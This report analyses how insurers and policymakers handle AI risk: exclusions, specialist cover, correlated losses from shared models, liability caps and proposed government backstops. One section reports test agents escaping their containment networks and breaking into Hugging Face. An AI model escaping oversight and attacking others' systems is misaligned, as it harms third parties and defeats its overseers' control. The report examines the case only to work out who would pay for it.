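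FDD's claim about cost depends on who would pay the surcharges. If the government paid $50 billion after an attack, it could charge cyber policyholders 3% of their premiums, the highest optional surcharge that the terrorism programme allows. Even if American cyber premiums had tripled from their 2020 level to $12 billion, this would raise $360 million a year, and the government would need about 139 years to recover its money. The same surcharge on the $250 billion of premiums assumed earlier for the terrorism programme would take less than seven years, but most of the money would come from businesses that had never bought cyber insurance.

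It would be simpler to adapt the terrorism programme when Congress renews it, though Hermann questions whether a scheme designed for physical attacks can realistically work for cyberterrorism. In March 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on possible changes that would encourage companies to insure against cyberterrorism. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), published that June, modelled three cyber events: ransomware attacks on an email provider and on a widely used operating system, and the sudden cancellation of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

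GAO still lists both of its 2022 recommendations as open. As of April 2026, the Treasury had not told GAO when the assessment would end or when Congress would see the results.

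## 2023 to 2026: Insurers' response to AI

American property insurers did little about state cyberattacks until after NotPetya, but they have moved sooner on artificial intelligence. By mid-2026 many had filed to exclude generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) from ordinary liability policies, although few claims had arrived and few insurers had used the exclusions. A few specialists sell AI cover with limits of up to about $50 million per customer. The companies that build the most capable models are exposed to far larger losses, and one of them, Anthropic, has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

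### What ordinary policies still cover

Most business policies were written without AI in mind, so insurers often have to pay for AI losses because nothing excludes them, as they once did for cyberattacks. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers cover are "silent" in this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), the law firm Jones Day writes that general or product liability insurance often applies to accidents involving self-driving cars, and that employment practices insurance may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool.

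A table that Aon drew up in 2023, reproduced in Jia and colleagues' report for the Geneva Association, sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and treats the table as evidence that insurers are retreating. But the table predates the new exclusions, and a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. Some exclusions are also normal, such as employment insurance not covering a patent dispute. The table is more useful for finding losses that fall between policies. Covering money lost to a deepfake fraud, for example, may require a separate crime policy.

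### Three exclusions and a broader one

ISO, which drafted the 2006 virus exclusion, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions differ in the injuries and policies they affect, according to a description from ISO's parent company, Verisk, in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

Suppose a chatbot on a paint maker's website gives one customer dangerous advice on mixing chemicals, and the customer is hurt. It falsely tells another customer that a rival's paint is toxic, and the rival sues. The table shows which claims the insurer would still pay, assuming it would have paid both without an exclusion.

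| Exclusion | Where it applies | Injured customer | Defamed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | No | No |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Yes | No |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | No | Never part of this cover |
| W.R. Berkley's wording | Liability policies that include it | No | No |

Berkley, an American commercial insurer, wrote its own exclusion. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes the exclusion, which bars claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". It extends beyond generative AI and applies even if the policyholder has not used AI. Hamilton Select, another insurer, excludes only the use of generative AI "by the insured".

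CSIS argues that Berkley could refuse a claim based on a weak assertion that AI was involved, because the wording requires only an allegation. That is a fair criticism, though a plaintiff who wants the insurer to pay would have good reason not to mention AI.

The ISO forms are also broad, since they apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts this phrase with narrower exclusions that bar only claims "for" a particular loss, and warns that broad phrasing may catch losses with only an incidental link to AI. Broad wording can also hurt the insurer. A judge may find a definition that includes predictive text ambiguous, and judges resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, as they did in Merck's dispute with its insurers.

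### Filing an exclusion and using it

American insurers generally file new wording with state regulators before using it. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, and by April regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

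The first figure is large mainly because it includes a separate filing for each state. If 60 insurers each filed one form in 49 states, there would be 2,940 filings.

An insurer that files an AI exclusion can choose whether to use it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, and a spokesman later said that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions so far as limited. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers that filed exclusions will probably start using them soon.

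The AI exclusions now on file may become common. ISO's virus exclusion also began as a form on file, and by 2020 most business interruption policies had a broad exclusion of that kind. But filing a form costs an insurer very little, so the filings are weak evidence that insurers expect enormous losses from AI. It would be stronger evidence if insurers put the exclusions into most policies and refused to remove them for an extra premium.

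### Marsh's letter

In October 2026 Nick Studer, head of Marsh's insurance broking arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions. On a call with investors that month, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

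Studer's main argument is that most AI risks are developments of risks that insurers already cover, and that nobody will be able to separate the AI from the other causes of a loss. In an example from the National Law Review article, a doctor's AI note-taking tool invents a critical detail, the doctor misses it, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. Medical malpractice insurance should pay if the doctor read the note and overlooked the mistake. If the software had used the invented detail in a prescription without a doctor's review, the insurer could argue that no professional had made an error.

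Marsh acts for insurance buyers, so it has an interest in broad cover. But it could also earn commission on the specialist policies that exclusions would make necessary, which makes its opposition to exclusions a little more persuasive. Studer does accept that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may create new exposures, and Verisk is considering further optional exclusions for agents.

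### Cover on sale

Several insurers and start-ups now sell policies that name AI as a covered cause of loss. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. It examines each model first and bases the price partly on the model's error rate. The policy can pay the model's user without a lawsuit. For example, if a lender's mortgage-screening tool had a guaranteed error rate of 2% but made mistakes on 5% of 10,000 applications, such a policy might pay for the 300 extra mistakes.

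Armilla, backed by two Lloyd's syndicates, covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. In China the state insurer PICC is trying out a policy for content that infringes copyright or harms someone's reputation. CSIS puts the highest limits on these specialist products at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

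Besides setting limits, some policies cover only a named model doing a declared job, and some exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law. That exclusion could apply to most large language models. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policies is mainly for companies that develop their own models, so it may not help a company that only uses ChatGPT.

In a Geneva Association survey by Jia and colleagues of 600 people who influence their companies' insurance decisions, more than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These figures are probably too high, because the association's members are insurers' chief executives and respondents did not have to buy anything. The differences between companies are more informative. Those that used AI heavily or had suffered severe failures were the most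 willing to pay, which points to adverse selection.

### One defect, thousands of claims

A foundation model is a large AI model that many companies build into their own products. Only a few developers supply the leading ones. If a model has a defect, such as a tendency to misread a certain kind of medical record, every product built on it may have the same defect.

Suppose an insurer has 5,000 AI policies with a limit of $5 million each, and each customer has a 1% yearly chance of a full loss, independently of the others. The insurer can expect 50 claims a year, or $250 million. In a one-in-200 year it pays about $345 million, and the pricing formula used earlier gives a premium of roughly $52,000 per policy.

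Now suppose that 40% of the customers use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a defect that causes a full loss at half of those customers. If the defect occurs, the insurer receives 1,000 extra claims at once and owes another $5 billion. The average customer's yearly chance of a loss rises only from 1% to 1.2%, but the premium almost triples, to $150,000, because the insurer needs enough capital to cover a year in which the defect occurs.

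Reinsurance helps less with AI losses than with hurricane losses, because insurers in Tokyo and Toronto have customers who use the same AI models. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

An insurer could limit the danger by capping its total cover for customers of each developer, but it would need to know which model each customer used. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in mid-2025 and found that underwriters collected little information about customers' use of AI.

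The example probably overstates how closely the losses would move together. Companies use different versions of a model and give it different instructions, and many have employees who check its output. A defect that produces bad advice might also lead to lawsuits spread over years, which would give an insurer time to raise money. A defect that shut down systems everywhere on the same day would be closer to the example.

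### Berliner's criteria applied to AI

Jia and colleagues graded generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria of insurability. The middle column summarises their reasons, and the last column shows which criteria CSIS lists as failed in its two accounts of the report.

| Criterion | The Geneva Association's assessment | Failure, according to CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Hard to judge unless someone tests the output systematically | Neither account |
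| Maximum possible loss | Faulty code or misinformation could cause very large, possibly systemic losses | Both |
| Average loss per event | Possibly high, because of fines and damaged reputations | One |
| Loss frequency | Hard to estimate now, but probably sufficient in the medium term | The other |
| Information | Insurers struggle to check the risk or how customers manage it | Both |
| Premium | Uncertainty raises the price, which small companies may not afford | Neither |
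| Cover limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits | Neither |
| Public policy | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable | Neither |
| Legal restrictions | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | Neither |

CSIS is consistent about two of the insurability criteria that generative AI fails, but contradicts itself on the third. The Geneva Association's text suggests that the third is average loss, because it warns of "unusually high average losses" but expects losses to become frequent enough to insure. It also says that the worst verdicts are all on actuarial criteria, so generative AI fails none of the market and societal criteria outright, though it passes none of them easily. The Geneva Association calls its grading subjective and offers it as a basis for discussion, so the count of three failures shouldn't carry much weight.

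CSIS supports the verdict on average loss with cases ranging from about 800 Canadian dollars, for a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. It attributes all of them to AI that confidently produces false content, but the settlement concerned copying. An insurer would price copyright claims and chatbot mistakes separately, as it does libel and theft, and the range of losses within each category would be narrower.

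The information problem is the most convincing of the failures. A company can change its AI model, or the instructions it gives the model, the day after it buys a policy. The reinsurers interviewed in the early 1990s also turned risks down because they doubted the quality of the information.

### The laboratories' own cover

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed.

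Many of those who describe the shortage also earn money from AI insurance. Testudo sells it, and so does the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The latter's co-founder Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, spoke to the same newspaper about gaps in the laboratories' cover. Testudo also compiled the widely quoted figure that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a very low starting point. Aon and Marsh are brokers, but their accounts of the limits may still be accurate.

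OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers like BP's. A captive can give its owner access to reinsurers, but the owner still bears any loss the captive doesn't pass on to them.

The laboratories also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says that other developers offer comparable terms. If a company pays $200,000 a year for a model and a defect costs it $20 million, it can recover at most 1% of its loss. The main exception is that the large developers promise to cover customers against intellectual property infringement claims. Customers accept the caps partly because they have few other suppliers.

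A liability cap in a developer's contract binds only the customers who sign it. Someone injured by a customer's chatbot can still recover full damages if a court finds the developer liable, whereas the cap in the Price-Anderson Act applies to every victim of a reactor accident. Because contractual caps mainly protect developers from their customers' losses, they help least in a catastrophe where most victims are not customers.

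Anthropic made its share prospectus public on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. The list of risks fills 94 of the document's 335 pages. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, Anthropic says that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate, may have" enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. The company adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

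Lawyers write such passages partly to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, which are weaker if the prospectus warned of the risk. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The passage gives no probability or amount, so it is poor evidence of how large the harm could be, but its statement about insurance is plausible.

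Press reports put Anthropic's possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Even so, the company might not be able to pay for a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon by itself. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about a quarter of what the spill cost BP, so most of its value depends on investors' hopes for its growth. A disaster caused by its models would damage those hopes just as the company needed to raise money. AIG faced a similar problem in 2008.

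### Who would pay for the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the networks meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. The table applies common policy wordings to the case, but the two companies' actual policies may differ.

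| Policy | Would it probably pay? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cyber policy | Yes, for investigation and repairs | An AI exclusion, if it has one |
| Hugging Face's property policy | No | No physical damage, unless the policy counts data |
| OpenAI's general liability policy | No | Data is usually not tangible property |
| OpenAI's cyber policy | Unclear | Such policies mainly cover attacks on the customer's own systems |
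| OpenAI's professional liability policy | Unclear | The agents were taking a test, not serving a client |
| OpenAI's specialist AI policy, if it has one | Unclear | Some cover only a model's declared use |
| OpenAI's policy for directors and officers | Only if someone sues its executives | Exclusions for cyber incidents |

A cyber insurer usually pays the victim of an intrusion unless a state carried it out. The insurer could then try to recover its money from OpenAI, whose own cover is much less certain than the victim's.

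Liability policies also normally exclude harm that the policyholder intended. An insurer could argue that the break-in was deliberate because the agents chose to do it, and OpenAI could reply that no employee had intended it. Policies written for human employees don't settle whether an agent's choice counts as the company's.

If Hugging Face's customers had sued it over the intrusion, and its liability policy had contained Berkley's exclusion, the insurer could have refused to pay because someone else's AI had carried out the attack. As with the exclusion of state cyberattacks, coverage would have depended on who or what the attacker was, which the victim can't control.

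### Will a market form, as it did for cyber?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a market for AI insurance to develop as the cyber insurance market did. Jia and colleagues describe a similar path. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, covered little and had very low limits. As insurers gained experience, they broadened the cover and sold it as a separate product, while excluding cyber losses from their other policies. The AI insurance market already has both narrow specialist policies and exclusions.

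The evidence so far mostly supports them. Insurers with plenty of capital are selling small limits, which they would not do if they thought the risk impossible to price at any size. Ordinary policies still pay for many AI losses. New insurers are entering the market, and buyers say they want the product. CSIS fears that a lack of cover could bring AI adoption to "a screeching halt", but companies have kept adopting AI while insurers filed exclusions for it. The lack of terrorism cover in 2002 also probably did much less damage to construction than lobbyists claimed.

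The cyber insurance precedent is less reassuring about speed and size. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and AI models change much faster than that. Many cyber insurers still exclude infrastructure failures and attacks that cripple a state, which would cause losses for many policyholders at once. If AI insurance develops in the same way, companies will be able to buy cover for a chatbot's libel or a robot's accident, but not much for a defect in a model that thousands of them share. The consultancy Deloitte predicts that AI insurance could bring in $4.7 billion of premiums a year worldwide by 2032, less than the $5 billion that a single defect cost one insurer in the earlier example.

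## 2024 to 2026: Proposals for an AI liability regime and backstop

Since 2024, academics, insurers and a few employees of AI companies have proposed ways to pay for AI losses too large for private insurers to cover. Most of the proposals adapt the Price-Anderson Act, and some borrow from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. No government had adopted any of them by the summer of 2026.

Some of the people behind these proposals could profit from them. Trout, who wrote or led several of them, is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He finished his earlier papers before he joined, and the company did not fund them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers of AI systems, funded the CSIS report, which recommends such verifiers.

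### Developer liability with a cap

In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed that companies developing the most capable AI models should pay for every "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A law could define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the harm to infrastructure such as power grids.

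Under Trout's proposal, the developer would owe damages even if it had been careful, and victims could claim from nobody else. If a bank's AI agent set off a payments crisis, victims would sue the company that trained the model, not the bank. Trout reasons that developers can prevent such accidents at the lowest cost, especially as models act more independently and customers understand less about how the models work.

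Trout would also cap the developer's liability. A developer already can't pay more than it has, so a cap need not make it more careless. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets causes $100 billion of harm. Under a $50 billion cap with compulsory insurance up to that amount, victims collect $50 billion instead of $20 billion, and the developer pays for the insurance every year. He thinks a cap far above roughly $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful, though he offers that figure only as an example.

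Compulsory insurance would also correct a selection effect. Companies that underestimate a danger spend less on avoiding it and can grow faster, so the leading developers may be the ones that underestimate it most. Insurance would make them pay a yearly premium based on an outsider's estimate of the danger.

The weak point is the supply of cover. OpenAI's insurance for AI risks reportedly stops at $300 million, and $200 billion would be a quarter of the world's reinsurance capital. A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), suggested that the government should cover what insurers can't. Every developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would cover developers directly instead of reinsuring their insurers, so that it could influence developers' behaviour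 itself. A fee based only on computation would be easy to collect, but careful and careless developers would pay the same for training runs of equal size.

### Layers of private and public money

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes spreading the cost of an AI catastrophe over several payers. Its 37 authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but most do not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper argues that companies could buy billions of dollars of ordinary AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards, and it treats catastrophes separately.

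Private money would pay for the first part of a catastrophe and the government would pay for the rest. The private part could come from insurers, catastrophe bonds and a mutual owned by the leading developers, modelled on the nuclear utilities' mutual. The authors don't expect commercial insurers to supply most of the capacity. If a developer went bankrupt, the law could require the rest of the industry to cover the developer's unpaid liability. The authors call the proportions in their diagram illustrative and leave a full treatment to a later paper.

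CSIS recommends a similar order of payers, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions below the government's layer. It attributes those amounts to Trout's group and considers them less important than the order. Congress would have to define in advance which failures of a widely used model qualify, how large the total loss must be, and which official certifies it. CSIS cites Merck's long dispute with its insurers over the war exclusion as a warning about unclear triggers.

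Both groups describe the government as the last payer under Price-Anderson. But since 1982, the Act has not required the government to pay anything above the industry's layer for large reactors. It promises only that Congress will consider the matter. A copy of the current Act for AI would therefore have no guaranteed government layer. The proposals are closer to the 1957 version, in which the government promised to pay up to $500 million.

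CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but not start it until a national database of AI incidents provides loss data. The database would help insurers price routine claims but would be much less useful for catastrophes. Even thousands of reports of chatbot errors cannot establish whether a $100 billion loss has a yearly chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. If Congress waits for that kind of evidence, a catastrophe could happen before the scheme starts.

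*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes a wider scheme of government-backed insurance, similar to Price-Anderson, with its own pricing model and oversight. It would cover harms that include those from self-driving cars and from tools that assess patients' risks. Those technologies would mostly injure people one at a time, and insurers can handle such injuries once they have enough claims to set a price. A compensation fund like the one for childhood vaccines seems a better fit for them than a scheme built around rare accidents.

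### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a 2026 article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposed that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds, as insurers do for hurricanes.

The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because nobody knows the true odds, they would demand another four to six times that amount, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five large developers each paid about $10 million, the total of $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the proposal, regulation could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. A $5 billion market would cover 5% of a $100 billion loss.

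The bond also needs a trigger, and each option has a drawback. A court award would match the actual damage, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might not coincide with any harm. Investors could instead pay when AI losses across the industry passed a threshold. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was at fault, but each developer would have less to gain from being careful.

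*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the absence of catastrophe bonds for AI losses to the lack of an accepted trigger. Hurricanes have names and measurable wind speeds, but the withdrawal of an AI model is not a reliable sign of losses, because a developer can withdraw a faulty model that has caused insurers no loss or leave one running while losses build up.

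Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay investors a lower rate, to encourage safety. The incentive would be small at first. If a poor score raised the rate from 10% to 14%, a developer with $100 million of cover would pay $4 million more a year, a small sum for a company as large as Anthropic.

AI Frontiers also suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers and regulators had assumed. But investors might avoid the bonds for other reasons. A disaster large enough to trigger a payment would probably also push down technology shares, so investors who owned both would lose money on both at once.

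### Yearly scenario exercises

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose estimating the cost of an imagined AI disaster every year as a substitute for loss data, as the Treasury already does for terrorism. The Treasury publishes a detailed scenario, and all but the smallest insurers in the terrorism programme must estimate what they would owe. At least 90% of these insurers respond, and the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and disable a large cloud provider for up to a week. In an earlier model, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

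An AI exercise could ask insurers what they would owe if a widely used model gave dangerous medical advice for a month. Many would have to add up their exposure across separate kinds of policy, which few had done before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government could use the totals to choose a retention and a ceiling for a backstop. The totals would not show how much to charge for it, because each estimate assumes that the disaster has happened.

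Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster might spread worldwide and trigger others, so the exercise might have to be far larger than the terrorism version. They still favour trying it, partly because insurers' estimates could correct exaggerated fears.

### A $100 billion loss under three regimes

Suppose a defect in one model costs thousands of businesses and their customers $100 billion. The developer has $500 million of liability insurance and $20 billion of assets that victims can reach. The table compares three regimes.

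- **Layered scheme:** Insurers pay $500 million, five developers share the next $20 billion equally, and the government pays the rest.
- **Copy of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act:** The affected insurers have combined deductibles of $20 billion and the industry's retention is $50 billion, as in the earlier terrorism examples. One column assumes that every victim is insured. The other assumes that insurance covers 60% of the losses, roughly the share of Marsh's large American clients that buy terrorism cover.
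- **Ordinary liability:** Victims sue the developer, win, and collect whatever it has.

| Who bears the cost ($ billion) | Layered scheme | Terrorism copy, all insured | Terrorism copy, 60% insured | Ordinary liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 0.5 | 36 | 28 | 0.5 |
| Developer at fault | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Other developers | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Businesses, through compulsory surcharges | 0 | 19.6 | 30.8 | 0 |
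| Taxpayers | 79.5 | 44.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Victims | 0 | 0 | 40 | 79.5 |

The layered scheme does the most for victims, who collect their full losses. It also costs taxpayers the most, unless the government later recovers the money from developers. If Congress copied Price-Anderson exactly, victims would have no guarantee of the $79.5 billion.

A copy of the terrorism Act would require very little from the developer. Insurers could sue the developer to recover what they had paid, but the Act collects from insurers and then from commercial policyholders, including businesses that use no AI. The government's cost falls to almost nothing in the 60% column because the surcharges nearly cover it and uninsured victims get no help. Congress would also need a new trigger, because the Act covers attempts to coerce the public or the government, and a developer's accident isn't one.

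Under ordinary liability, victims collect about 20 cents per dollar. They might collect less because they would first have to prove that the developer was at fault or the model was defective. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* calls ordinary liability an ineffective way to regulate uninsurable risks because of the judgment-proof problem. One of the richest technology companies, however, might pay the full $100 billion if its model were defective, as BP paid for its oil spill. A backstop that applied to that company would save it up to $96 billion.

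### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to AI because both could cause harm beyond what ordinary compensation can cover. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model. It also warns that the two industries are organised very differently, which affects each part of the design of an AI liability regime.

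The American nuclear scheme covers 95 reactors at known sites, whereas one AI model can run inside thousands of companies' products. The source of a reactor leak is clear, but when a hospital's AI software harms patients, someone has to show whether the model or the hospital's own instructions caused the mistake. The trigger for an AI backstop would therefore have to be based on total losses among all users of a named model, instead of an event at one site.

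The spread of AI also complicates the retention. Nuclear insurers rely on exclusions in their other policies to limit what one accident can cost them. Without similar exclusions for AI, an insurer could owe money for the same defect on the developer's policy and on hundreds of its customers' policies. Trout and colleagues want insurers to start excluding catastrophic AI losses from policies that now cover them without mentioning them. That would follow the nuclear pattern only if a dedicated policy replaced the lost cover. Otherwise, more victims would have no insurer to pay them.

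Price-Anderson depends heavily on a single regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, checks that owners can pay their contributions, decides whether an accident is extraordinary, and can close a plant. No American agency has those powers over AI. Congress would have to choose someone to certify an AI disaster, and the Treasury's record on terrorism is discouraging because it has never certified an attack.

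A pool also can't collect a retention from companies that no regulator has registered, such as foreign developers or groups that publish models for anyone to download. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 could provide a starting list of companies. It would require cutting-edge model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have a licensed verifier audit them every six months.

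Because a nuclear accident happens in one place, Price-Anderson can apply its cap to each accident. A faulty AI model might cause 10,000 separate losses in 30 countries over several months, and lawyers would argue over whether these were one event. The World Trade Center's leaseholder argued that two aircraft meant two full insurance payments. In the layered example, a court that found two events would double the industry's bill from $20 billion to $40 billion. The law would have to define an event by its cause, such as one defect in one version of a model, and by a time period.

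Many reactor owners contribute to the nuclear pool, each a modest amount, so if the owner of one reactor fails, the pool loses about 1% of its money. If one of five AI developers failed, the pool would lose a fifth, and the bankrupt company would probably be the one that caused the disaster. The other four would then owe $5 billion each, when their own customers might also be abandoning AI. Trout and colleagues also note that leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the American stock market's gains since ChatGPT launched in 2022. A disaster could therefore reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrived.

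AI developers can afford a much larger retention than reactor owners. A $4 billion share is about 25 times what an owner owes for each reactor after an accident. But a promise to pay later is less reliable when it comes from five companies that could all be in trouble at once, so the law should require them to set aside at least part of the money in advance. The richest developers may resist sharing costs at all, as the largest oil companies had reason to do.

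### Can insurers make AI safer?

Trout argued in 2025 that insurance reduces harm only when companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer is willing and able to correct them. He thinks leading AI developers meet the first condition because they race each other for customers, tend to be optimistic about their own products, and could not pay for the worst disasters.

To meet the second condition, Trout would make insurance compulsory only for catastrophic risks and only for a few major developers. One specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, would cover them all, so no competitor could undercut it by asking fewer questions. He would bar pure captives, which leave a developer to inspect itself. He thinks a mandate that covered routine risks and let developers choose how to insure would be worse.

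In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (September 2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff draw on lessons from cyber insurance to explain their scepticism about relying on liability and insurance for AI. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

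Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, a second check when a user logs in, a standard cybersecurity precaution. An insurer can easily ask whether a company uses such a check, but judging whether an AI model might deceive its testers is much harder. It is harder still when developers restrict access to their most powerful models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A broker's analysis quoted by CSIS concluded that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

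The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The cyber insurance market didn't meet Trout's conditions, because many insurers competed for customers and covered mostly routine losses. Trout's conditions therefore predict the failure that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Today's AI insurance market doesn't meet them either, because several start-ups compete to sell policies with small limits. Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about what will happen if governments leave the market alone.

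Trout's alternative relies mainly on the example of nuclear power, where inspections worked partly because a regulator could close a plant. His own company also concedes, in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, that insurers can't effectively encourage good behaviour if they can't model a technology's risks.

Both sides want better incident data. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form. Trout's group prefers voluntary, anonymous reporting for most incidents and mandatory disclosure for severe ones. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

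CSIS hopes private verifiers will do the inspections that insurers can't. Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027, and companies whose AI systems pass can use the result as evidence in court. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers will choose and pay their own verifiers, and may shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the state would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would prevent obvious conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still lose a client by being strict. An insurer that relied on the verifiers' reports would at least be risking its own money, though that did not stop AIG and the bond insurers from trusting the ratings.

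### Would a backstop subsidise risk?

Leung and colleagues compared six ways of covering a failure in a widely used model and rated a government backstop the worst for moral hazard. The $100 billion example shows why. If the disaster has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $200 million a year. A safety test that costs $10 million a year and halves that chance is clearly worth doing, because it prevents $100 million of expected harm a year.

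Under ordinary liability, the test would save the developer $20 million a year, so the developer would pay for it. Under the layered scheme, the developer would pay only $4 billion after a disaster, and the test would save it $4 million a year. A developer that considered only its legal bills would skip the test. But it would also want to protect its reputation, and the other four developers would have a reason to press it to be careful.

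A backstop would change developers' incentives as soon as Congress promised it, even if no disaster followed. CSIS says that an unused backstop "would cost nothing", which is true of the budget, but developers might take more risks because of the promise.

Trout and colleagues reply that the government already backs the industry for free, because everyone knows it could hardly refuse to help after a disaster. If it commits in advance, it can ask for things in return, such as premiums, security measures and access for inspectors. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

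Charging the developer a premium would work well in theory. If the government has a 1 in 500 chance each year of paying $79.5 billion, its expected cost is $159 million a year. If it charged that amount and halved the premium for passing the safety test, passing would save the developer about $84 million a year in total. But the fair premium would be about $1.6 billion if the true chance is 1 in 50, and $16 million if it is 1 in 5,000. Governments also tend to charge too little, as Congress did for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

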